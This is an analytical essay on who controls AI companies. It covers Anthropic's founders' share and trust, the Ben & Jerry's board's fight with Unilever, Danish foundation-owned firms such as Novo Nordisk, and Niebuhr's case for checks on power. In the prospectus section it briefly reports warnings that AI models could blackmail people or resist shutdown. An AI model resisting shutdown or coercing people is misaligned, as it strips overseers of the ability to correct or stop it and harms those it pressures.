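This pressure does not depend on votes. All seven companies in the private sale received non-voting Class N shares, but five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy Anthropic stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, which rewards Anthropic for building quickly.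 Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

Founders usually lose some control each time their company sells stock to pay for expansion, which gives them a reason to hesitate. Anthropic can sell new Class A shares to pay for more data centres without reducing its founders' 50.1% of the votes. The design that protects the founders from investors may therefore also encourage the company to grow.

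### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. It also warns that its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create existential risks, according to an article in The Register that Tsai quotes. An investor who reads this can hardly claim later that she wasn't warned that a safety decision might lower her returns.

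The warnings are weaker evidence that Anthropic will make such decisions, because companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic even played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, investors who believed the milder version may resist expensive board decisions, although they will not have the votes to stop them.

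He also reads the business plan as resting on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many safety researchers consider it one of the most dangerous steps a laboratory could take, because people may become unable to follow what their systems are doing. Anthropic's plan for paying $900 billion therefore gives it a reason to hurry toward a step that its mission gives it a reason to approach slowly.

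### Does the founders' share add anything?

Supporters of founder control usually argue that it lets a company plan beyond the next quarter. Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A hedge fund that disliked a costly delay at an ordinary listed company could buy shares and campaign for new directors, but at Anthropic it could not win a board seat unless the founders consented or disagreed with one another.

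There is some evidence that investors do well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the most promising companies can most easily insist on unequal votes, so the votes may not be the cause of the higher returns. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, which can be high even when a company treats the public badly.

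This defence is also weakened because the trust already protected Anthropic from impatient investors. If investors had held the general vote, they could have elected three of the seven directors, but they could not have dismissed the chief executive or sold the company unless at least one of the trust's directors agreed. The founders' share protects those three seats as well, and it gives the founders a veto over the largest decisions and the leading role in any attempt to overrule the trust. The founders could use most of this power against the trustees as well as against investors.

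A defender can reply that three hostile directors would still do damage, for example by demanding information, voting with a wavering trust appointee or making every disagreement public. Investors with a majority of the general vote might also have kept their old role in the override, and the trustees would then have had to worry about the share price. These are fair points and make the founders' share look more useful, but they don't show that seven insiders were the right people to hold it.

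### "Distinctly equipped"

Anthropic justifies the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Niebuhr criticized a similar argument when he complained that defenders of strong rulers were pessimistic about everyone except the ruler. The founders gave themselves the deciding vote on the assumption that a financial interest can distort investors' judgment but that their own judgment would remain sound.

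Niebuhr could have criticized the founders' power without accusing them of greed. They have promised to give away most of their fortunes, and their special share pays nothing. But the promise doesn't reduce the share's votes, and Niebuhr thought that sincere believers in a mission are especially ready to think their own power serves it.

The founders could be right about their abilities. They understand the technology better than most investors do, and Amodei put a good deal of money at risk when he refused the Pentagon. Niebuhr's objection is that the public cannot rely on this. The seven people best equipped to lead Anthropic in 2026 may no longer be so after a decade of wealth and deference, and under the present rules they are the main judges of their own fitness.

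The best argument for the founders is that somebody has to hold the general vote, and otherwise it would go to Class A shareholders, many of whom have a clearer interest in a higher share price and no particular commitment to the mission. The founders also left a majority of the board to trustees who own no shares, and by Mowshowitz's account the founders cannot overrule those trustees without the employees. They would have had little reason to accept this if they had trusted themselves completely. Niebuhr wanted an authority strong enough to govern and someone else strong enough to resist it. On paper, Anthropic has come closer to that than OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors also direct the business.

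The reply is more convincing about the rules than about the people who have to use them. The trustees took 17 months to fill the seats that gave them a majority, and one trustee left to become an Anthropic executive. The employees depend on the founders for their jobs. No attorney general supervises the arrangement, so the public has to hope that some people in Anthropic's own circle will stand up to others. The public would have much more reason for that hope if the trust's directors outvoted the founders on something expensive and the founders accepted it.

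## Ben & Jerry's independent board under Unilever

Mission guardians at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gained the power to overrule the company's owner when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. They used this power quietly for two decades before the arrangement broke down publicly. When they overruled Unilever on an expensive matter, Unilever did not accept the decision. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever let self-appointed guardians overrule profit-seeking investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

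### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. In 2000 Unilever offered $326 million for the company, which had yearly sales of $237 million. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share control with an independent board.

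The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose who filled them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

| The independent board had | Unilever kept |
|---|---|
| Primary responsibility for the social mission | The choice of chief executive, after consulting one or two directors |
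| A veto over new products, recipes, marketing and use of the trademark, where these would damage the brand's integrity | Finances and daily operations |
| The division of the company's charitable giving | Everything the agreement did not give to the board |

The board could therefore say no, but every employee ultimately reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. The agreement was also vague about the mission. The mission's objectives could evolve as long as they stayed consistent with the company's historical ones, and the company's articles described the mission as both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

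In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. This is the directors' best claim to a costly decision in the quiet years, but nobody has published how much the closure would have saved. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients, though that may have benefited Unilever too by helping a premium brand.

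### The West Bank decision

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

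The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that line against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Fried and Reiter note that Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

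They also argue that the board exceeded its powers, because the company's historical mission had nothing to do with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and taking a side in it was partisan. The directors reply that they had already restricted uses of the trademark on human rights grounds, and that Unilever at first supported their decision, though Fried and Reiter say it objected from the start.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring to him the business in Israel and the territories, along with rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed, but Unilever responded that the deal had already closed (Fortune, 2022).

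Unilever and the board settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent. It later agreed to pay at least $20 million over ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

### The directors' account of what followed

The truce lasted less than two years before the directors sued again in November 2024. In a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), they allege that Unilever blocked donations to Human Rights Watch and other groups, and that it threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members over a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They say it also stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because the post mentioned him. An arbitrator had already found Unilever's first refusal of the donations reasonable.

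The chief executive, Dave Stever, had started at the company as a tour guide more than 30 years earlier. The directors say that a Unilever executive told him to fix his board and said, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit in September 2025, which Gioino links to Stever's removal.

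Unilever also cut off money to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the company funds, saying its trustees resisted basic oversight. The directors call the audit behind this decision a pretext, since it was the first in 24 years and came after they expanded their lawsuit. They say the audit found no wrongdoing, but also that Unilever has never shown them the report.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Magnum had told investors that the unusual governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within ten days it introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and told the rest to sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that they resigned instead, leaving two directors, both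 linked to Magnum or Unilever.

The directors argue that their disqualification by Magnum was really a removal, made without the majority request that the 2000 agreement requires. They also quote Ronald Soiefer, formerly Unilever's chief counsel, who had described the board as permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Magnum accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). She is suing both companies for defamation.

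### Who can enforce the agreement?

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

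Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. Either the directors who brought this case never had that power, or it was narrower than it sounded. If the ruling stands, the board has duties toward the mission that generally only the company, which Magnum owns, can enforce in court.

Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum had earlier indicated that it would pick a new independent chair, who would appoint the others. Directors chosen this way have a weaker claim to independence than those they replaced, however well qualified they are. Cohen says that Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump,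 while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). The new directors' first serious disagreement with Magnum should show which description is more accurate.

### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the same time. For the fall, they cite a July 22 news story, published three days after the announcement, whose headline attributes the drop to rising commodity prices. Comparing Unilever's shares with its competitors' over those three days would give a better estimate of the damage from the announcement.

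Gioino gives a larger loss, of $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months, so other causes are even harder to rule out. In January 2022, for example, investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September, but the failed bid makes it hard to attribute his departure to the ice cream dispute. The dispute may have contributed, because the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had joined Unilever's board in July, had urged Jope to end the boycott.

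Several American states sold Unilever shares in protest. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion at the time, and selling shares to another investor takes no money from the company. Unilever also lost sales in Muslim-majority countries because of anger over the war in Gaza (Fortune, 2024), so the conflict would have hurt its business even if Ben & Jerry's had said nothing.

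The legal fees, the management time and the roughly $25 million promised in the settlement are clearly costs of the dispute. The boycotts and bad publicity must also have cost something, probably much more than those, but nobody has shown that they cost billions.

### Fried and Reiter's case for an override

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because a company needs money and its investors, founders and staff all want growth. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that a company cannot reward guardians for achieving it. If guardians also choose their own successors, they are "agents without principals", and nobody can stop them from pursuing the mission foolishly.

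Fried and Reiter do not count harm to investors alone as failure, since guardians exist partly to sacrifice profit. They think the arrangement fails when there is "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted its ice cream out of the settlements, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. Fried and Reiter believe OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman at least partly over safety. He returned, while most of the directors and some safety-minded researchers left.

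They therefore prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can remove, and they credit Anthropic with such a "kill switch". Their comparison, written in May 2026, describes Anthropic before its stock market listing:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic before its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the guardians choose | All of them | Four of seven |
| Weight given to investors | None on safety, flexible elsewhere | Flexible on everything |
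| Guardians' vetoes | Safety decisions, major transactions, changes to the mission | No comparable vetoes |
| Can investors end the arrangement? | No | Yes, with a large enough majority |

Some decisions at Anthropic also needed the support of a particular investor-elected director or 61% of the board. Four of seven directors are only 57%, so the trust's appointees could not make those decisions alone. Fried and Reiter conclude that Anthropic is much less likely to have a crisis like the other two. They do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, but think the risk will grow as new directors replace the current ones.

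Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That is a reason to check the paper's account of Ben & Jerry's against the directors' own, but the argument for an override doesn't depend on his neutrality.

### Too much power, or too little?

Three firms are too few to support much of a conclusion. If crises were bound to hit two of the three at random, they would hit the two without an override one time in three. Anthropic had also had less time for a crisis to develop. OpenAI's structure lasted more than four years before its crisis and Ben & Jerry's lasted 21, while Anthropic's trust was not yet three years old when the paper appeared and had only just gained a board majority. Fried and Reiter admit they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis.

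The Ben & Jerry's case also supports the opposite remedy, which is to give such boards more power. The directors failed to stop the ice cream sales because Unilever could transfer the business without their consent. If they could have blocked the transfer, they would still have cost Unilever money, but they would probably have got what they wanted. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) takes roughly this view, warning that a subsidiary with a social purpose is vulnerable to an unchecked parent company and needs stronger legal protection. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Either would be a fair criticism of their judgment, but not evidence that they had too much power.

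A more basic problem with an override is that it weakens guardians when they are most useful, which is when investors really dislike their plans. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to "back off" in that situation. Suppose Anthropic's trustees want its directors to hold back a model, which would cost shareholders $50 billion. If the shareholders agree that the model is dangerous, an ordinary board might have held it back anyway, but if they think the trustees are being hysterical, they can remove the trustees.

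Fried and Reiter reply that investors would hesitate to remove guardians when humanity was truly at risk, partly for fear of public anger or government intervention. This assumes that investors would recognize the danger, and they have a financial reason to be slow to do so. A high voting threshold gives guardians some protection. If removal takes 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can block it. Even so, Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society". Anthropic's listing has since moved most of this power from outside investors to its founders and employees, so the kill switch may no longer give investors the protection that Fried and Reiter praise.

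Fried and Reiter are right to worry about guardians who answer to nobody, and Niebuhr would have shared the worry, but people other than investors could also hold guardians to account. When Unilever and the board disagreed about donations, an arbitrator decided whether Unilever's refusal was reasonable. The 2000 agreement could have sent disputes over the mission to someone similar, and barred Unilever from selling the Israeli business and the board from announcing a boycott until there was a ruling. Unilever would then not have decided the matter itself, though the directors might well have lost anyway, given how the company's articles described its mission.

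## Danish companies controlled by foundations

In Denmark, the body that protects a business often owns it, unlike the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, who lost to the company's owner. An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit with no owners that holds a controlling stake in a business. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of its stock market by value. The companies include the shipping group Maersk, the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since 1882.

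### Why nobody can buy them

An industrial foundation usually begins when an entrepreneur near the end of his career gives it his shares. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable, according to *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Ørberg and Lilja, 2024). The founder and his family may sit on the board but may not form a majority, and he can't keep a veto over changes to the foundation's purpose. The board needs a state authority's approval to change the purpose. Most scholars think the authority should agree only if the old purpose has become impossible or there are compelling reasons to drop it, though some think good reasons are enough.

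The founder picks the foundation's first directors, who usually choose their own successors. The Carlsberg Foundation is an exception because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board.

Novo Nordisk's A shares carry ten votes each, and its B shares, which trade on the stock market, carry one. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* reports that the A shares make up 24% of the share capital and hold 76% of the votes. Somebody who bought every B share would own three-quarters of the company but could still be outvoted by the A shares on any ordinary resolution. The A shares all belong to Novo Holdings, an investment company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Foundation's charter forbids it to sell its voting shares in Novo Holdings and requires its directors to stop Novo Holdings from selling the A shares. The directors therefore have no power to accept a bid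 for those shares, however high the price.

The Danish Business Authority supervises the foundations. It can replace directors who break the law or the charter, and it must approve any decision that could endanger the foundation, but it can't interfere in business decisions. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case serious enough for it to replace directors, which involved a foundation created to evade creditors. The beneficiaries generally can't sue.

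The authority also enforces whatever purpose the founder wrote into the charter, and founders tend to put the company first. Strictly enforcing such a charter would therefore protect the company. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, makes continuing and developing the Hempel companies the foundation's main purpose. Once it has secured that, the foundation gives from its profits to culture, science and other good causes.

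### Do the companies last longer?

Much of the evidence comes from Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the others. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, a much larger difference than these figures suggest.

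Survival rates measured from founding are biased toward foundation-owned companies. A founder might typically set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the business, so companies that failed young never had the chance to count as foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had already reached 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The gap is still large, though founders are presumably more likely to give a foundation a healthy company than a struggling one.

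The researchers counted a firm as gone if it went bankrupt or merged into another company. A firm whose shareholders sold it at a high price therefore counts as a failure to survive, while a firm whose owner may not sell is largely protected from disappearing this way. Because the survival figures partly measure the ban on selling, they are good evidence of independence but weaker evidence that foundations run companies well.

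The comparison with family firms is more revealing, because families also tend to hold on to their companies. These estimates adjust for size, profitability, industry and year:

| Foundation-owned firms had | Against all other firms | Against large firms | Against family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Odds of closing or merging in a year | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
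| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |
| Score for long-term investment, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

Foundation-owned firms clearly borrow less, which helps them through bad years. Otherwise their advantage over family firms is small or absent, and they score worse on investment than other large firms. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since founders who already think in decades may be more likely to set up foundations. They don't recommend forcing the structure on anyone.

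They also think it suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own earnings, which the leading AI companies can't do. Unequal voting rights let a company sell more shares without its foundation losing control. Novo Nordisk, for example, could more than triple its B shares before the A shares lost their voting majority, but the Danish foundations have generally been reluctant to dilute their control. American founders face another obstacle, a 1969 tax law that stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

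### Profit, pay and the distance between boards

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that foundation-owned firms among Denmark's 300 largest companies did slightly better than the rest between 1982 and 1992. Hansmann and Thomsen describe the profitability of foundation-owned companies as roughly equal to that of other companies. Economists would expect these companies to do badly, because their ultimate controllers can't be voted out, earn nothing extra when profits rise, and receive on average about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies get.

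They caution that foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms that are for sale, which removes them from the comparison and makes the remaining firms look better. Foundations short of capital may also take only the best projects and pass up other worthwhile ones, which raises their average return. Small foundation-owned firms seem to do worse than their competitors, while large ones do better.

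Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 foundation-owned firms. Some foundations share a whole board with the company, while others have separate directors and offices. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while those that shared more earned 3.8%. Companies with one or two shared directors did best, presumably because those directors could keep the foundation informed without dominating it. As Hansmann and Thomsen say, the gap looks too big to be the effect of separate boards alone. Greater separation on a broader index also predicted higher profits, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time, partly because the arrangements rarely changed.

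Denmark's savings banks fared worse. From 1988 the law let them become companies controlled by foundations, and initially required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. The directors were therefore largely supervising themselves, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do now. Of the 17 banks that converted, six survived to 2009. Some had failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011.

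Employees may benefit from foundation ownership. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025) says that employees of these companies earn more and stay longer. Thomsen co-wrote it, and the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations were among its funders, so it is partly advocacy. His 2018 study found no clear difference in how long-term the firms' employment policies were, but it measured changes in pay and staffing rather than pay levels.

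### Novo Nordisk's new board

In the case study *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk*, Thomsen (2016) credited the company's success partly to its long commitment to diabetes care. Novo Nordisk had outperformed its closest rivals for decades. By the summer of 2025 it was trying to revive sales of Wegovy, and in August Mike Doustdar became its chief executive.

On October 21, 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Fortune (2025) attributed this to a dispute over the pace of change. The board had proposed adding a few new skills while keeping some continuity, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a more extensive overhaul. The seven stepped down on November 14, and shareholders elected four replacements (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The new chairman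 was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chairs the Foundation. The Foundation had about 77% of the votes, so it didn't need any other shareholder's support.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had to set aside two of its own rules, one calling for an independent chairman and one barring people from serving at both the top and the bottom of the group. It explains in its *Novo Group Governance Principles* that the need for experienced leadership outweighed the need for distance. It expected Sørensen to stay for two or three years and asked him to help the new managers with "regaining the company's growth momentum". Having one shared director is within the range that Hansmann and Thomsen found best, but Sørensen chairs both boards.

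The episode leaves little doubt that the Foundation has real power, since its decision stood, unlike that of OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the Foundation was pushing its company toward faster growth, which employees and investors had much less reason to resist than a threat to their shares.

Whether changing the board served the public purpose depends on how one reads the Foundation's charter. Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* lists two objectives for the Foundation: providing a stable basis for the group's business and research, and supporting science and humanitarian work. A stronger company serves the first directly and the second through dividends, so the Foundation's directors were doing their job. But the reasons they gave were commercial. They changed the board because they thought the company was doing too badly, as an ordinary controlling shareholder would. By contrast,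 replacing directors for refusing to cut the price of Wegovy for patients who couldn't afford it would have cost the Foundation money.

Foundations are patient owners, but they still care about financial results. In Thomsen's 2018 study, managers left foundation-owned firms slightly less often than they left family firms in ordinary times, but more often after an operating loss.

### Independence and restraint

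Danish foundations are very good at keeping companies independent, but it doesn't follow that they make companies act against their own interest. The two are easy to confuse because both involve resisting shareholders. A company's managers usually want it to survive and stay independent, so a rule against selling it restrains investors who would like the money from a sale, while giving managers what they already want.

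A long time horizon removes some bad behaviour. An owner who expects to be around in 50 years has good reason to avoid a fraud that would come out in five, or a debt that might sink the company in a recession. The owner should also worry more about a disaster that would destroy the company than a shareholder with small stakes in 500 companies would. This advantage would matter for an AI company tempted to gamble.

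But an owner's patience helps only when the harm a company does eventually hurts the company too. The Carlsberg Foundation can plan for the next century and still earn more if people drink more beer. If only other people are ever harmed, a patient owner may profit from the harm for longer.

The European Law Institute says that foundation-owned companies also tend to do better on environmental and social measures. Some of this could be financial sacrifice, but it could also be profitable in the long run. The profit figures can't show which, because averages don't reveal whether individual companies gave up money on principle. Thomsen's main studies measure survival, borrowing, management turnover and profit. To find restraint, a researcher would have to search meeting minutes for cases where a foundation made its company give up money that the company wanted to keep.

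In the Danish system, the founder makes the clearest sacrifice by permanently giving up a fortune that his children might have inherited. But he does this only once, and the company can go on pursuing profit as before.

### What a stake does to the guardian

Suppose Novo Nordisk's directors wanted to withdraw a profitable drug because of a doubtful safety signal, at a cost to shareholders of DKK 10 billion. *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital* (Sørensen, 2026) reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 28.1% of the shares, so it would lose DKK 2.8 billion. With total assets of DKK 694 billion, it could afford that. But the Foundation's directors could oppose the withdrawal with a clear conscience, knowing that the money could otherwise have paid for medical research.

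Hansmann and Thomsen see the same incentive and mostly welcome it. They suggest that foundations with a charitable purpose will push harder for profit because it pays for the charity, and write that such foundations in effect "have a profit motive". This motive may help explain why the companies perform well, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a guardian to restrain a company. The foundation's directors resemble Niebuhr's soldier, whose unselfishness serves a selfish nation. They gain almost nothing personally, and their good cause gives them a respectable reason to want more sales.

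Trustees without a financial stake, like Anthropic's, would lose nothing by supporting the withdrawal, so they could more easily refuse the company. But they rely on the company's resources and have less reason to notice when it is badly run. A Danish foundation has its own income and can hire whomever it likes. The OpenAI Foundation, with its large shareholding, is closer to the Danish model and has the same reason to want the company to grow.

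Even a wealthy foundation may recruit its leaders from the industry it oversees. In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation, which has a large stake in the drug company Lundbeck, chose Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). He is probably well qualified to judge a drug company's financial performance, but someone with his background may be less inclined to ask whether its profits are too high.

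A founder could try to get the benefits of both arrangements by giving guardians voting shares with no claim on profits, together with a separate endowment invested in other businesses. The guardians could then pay for their own engineers and lawyers without needing the company's share price to rise. Somebody would still have to stop them from neglecting their purpose or wasting other people's money. A public supervisor like Denmark's could do that without owning shares, but only if the founder had written a purpose that went beyond keeping the company in business.

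## Can structure do what good intentions cannot? The arguments

Theologians have written a good deal about AI but very little about who controls AI companies, and there appears to be no full Christian realist study of the question. The nearest thing from a major church is *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) by Pope Leo XIV. Leo writes that a few companies control data, platforms and computing power, and that such concentrated power tends to escape public oversight. He asks for independent checks on these companies and warns against letting a small group decide what counts as moral for AI. But he writes within Catholic social teaching, a different tradition from Niebuhr's, and looks for remedies mainly in law and public oversight.

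Anthropic has sought religious advice, though mostly about its product. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, people who attended its meetings with religious thinkers in late March said the goal was to help refine Claude's constitution, the written principles that shape how the model responds. A co-founder came closer to Niebuhr's subject that May. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that commercial and geopolitical pressures influence every leading laboratory, including his own, as do "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He concluded that the laboratories need honest outside critics. Niebuhr would have agreed, but he would also have asked what those critics could do if the laboratories ignored them.

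The Christian realist case for structure therefore has to come from Niebuhr's own texts, and applying it to AI companies extends them.

### The case in five premises

1. People acting as a group are more selfish than the same people acting alone, and a good cause hides this from them.
2. Good intentions will therefore often give way when keeping them is expensive.
3. A group yields to a power that it does not control.
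4. People have enough sense of justice to set up such a power before they need it.
5. Whoever holds the power will be selfish too, so someone else must be able to resist them.

If all this is true, a company should answer to several separate powers, including at least one that it can't dismiss.

The histories of these companies show that good intentions often give way. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, OpenAI removed its profit caps, and xAI gave up its benefit status after about 13 months. But companies sometimes keep to their intentions, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. These histories can't show whether groups are more selfish than their members, because nobody measured the members separately.

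The claim about outside power has better support, since two attorneys general stopped a plan that the OpenAI nonprofit's directors had proposed. There is much less evidence that people can set up an effective check in advance. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay, and Ben & Jerry's kept a factory open, but both accounts come mainly from the guardians themselves. Guardians can also have interests of their own. One Anthropic trustee left for a senior job at the company, and Danish foundation directors want profits for their charities.

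### Can a group tie its own hands?

A company that writes its own restraints can usually rewrite them. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard picture of self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. This worked because he couldn't reach the knots, and his crew had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song.

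Few companies have made their commitments this hard to undo. Elon Musk, as xAI's only director, was able to undo its commitment with an amendment that nobody noticed. OpenAI wrote its profit caps into private contracts with investors, who were unlikely to object to higher ones. Anthropic's founders apparently need their employees' help to overrule the trust. A Danish founder who gives his shares to a foundation can't take them back, and a state authority supervises the foundation.

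Elster later had doubts about the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Much of what AI companies call self-restraint is also an attempt to bind others. Anthropic's founders made sure outside shareholders would rarely win a vote, and gave the deciding votes to themselves.

A company can bind itself through its structure, or the state can bind it by statute, which the company can't repeal. The two methods can work together. OpenAI's founders chose to register a charity in 2015, and this gave two attorneys general the power to refuse its directors' plan ten years later. Had the founders started an ordinary company, those officials would have had little say over its ownership. The founders' self-restraint lasted, to the extent it did, because they had given someone else the power to enforce it.

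The state may also push a company to be less restrained. In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of its models, and Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* criticizes other companies, notably OpenAI, for quickly stepping forward to do what Anthropic would not. Anyone who relies on the state to restrain a company has to consider what the state wants from it. Niebuhr would have objected to one official having all the control as much as to one founder having it.

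### Who guards the guardians?

Guardians are a group too, with friends, reputations and confidence in their own judgment. If they need a supervisor, the supervisor presumably needs one as well, and so on without end. Niebuhr gave up on finding a better guardian and instead wanted several flawed powers, each able to resist the others, so that nobody has to be at the top.

He took much of this from James Madison, who argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a constitution should make ambition counteract ambition. Madison wanted to tie officials' personal interests to the powers of their office, so that even vain or ambitious people would defend those powers. AI companies have paid little attention to this part of the design. Anthropic deliberately gives its trustees no financial reason to object to a risky decision, but they gain no credit for objecting either, because the company doesn't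 publish their advice. Publishing it would give even a vain trustee a reason to object.

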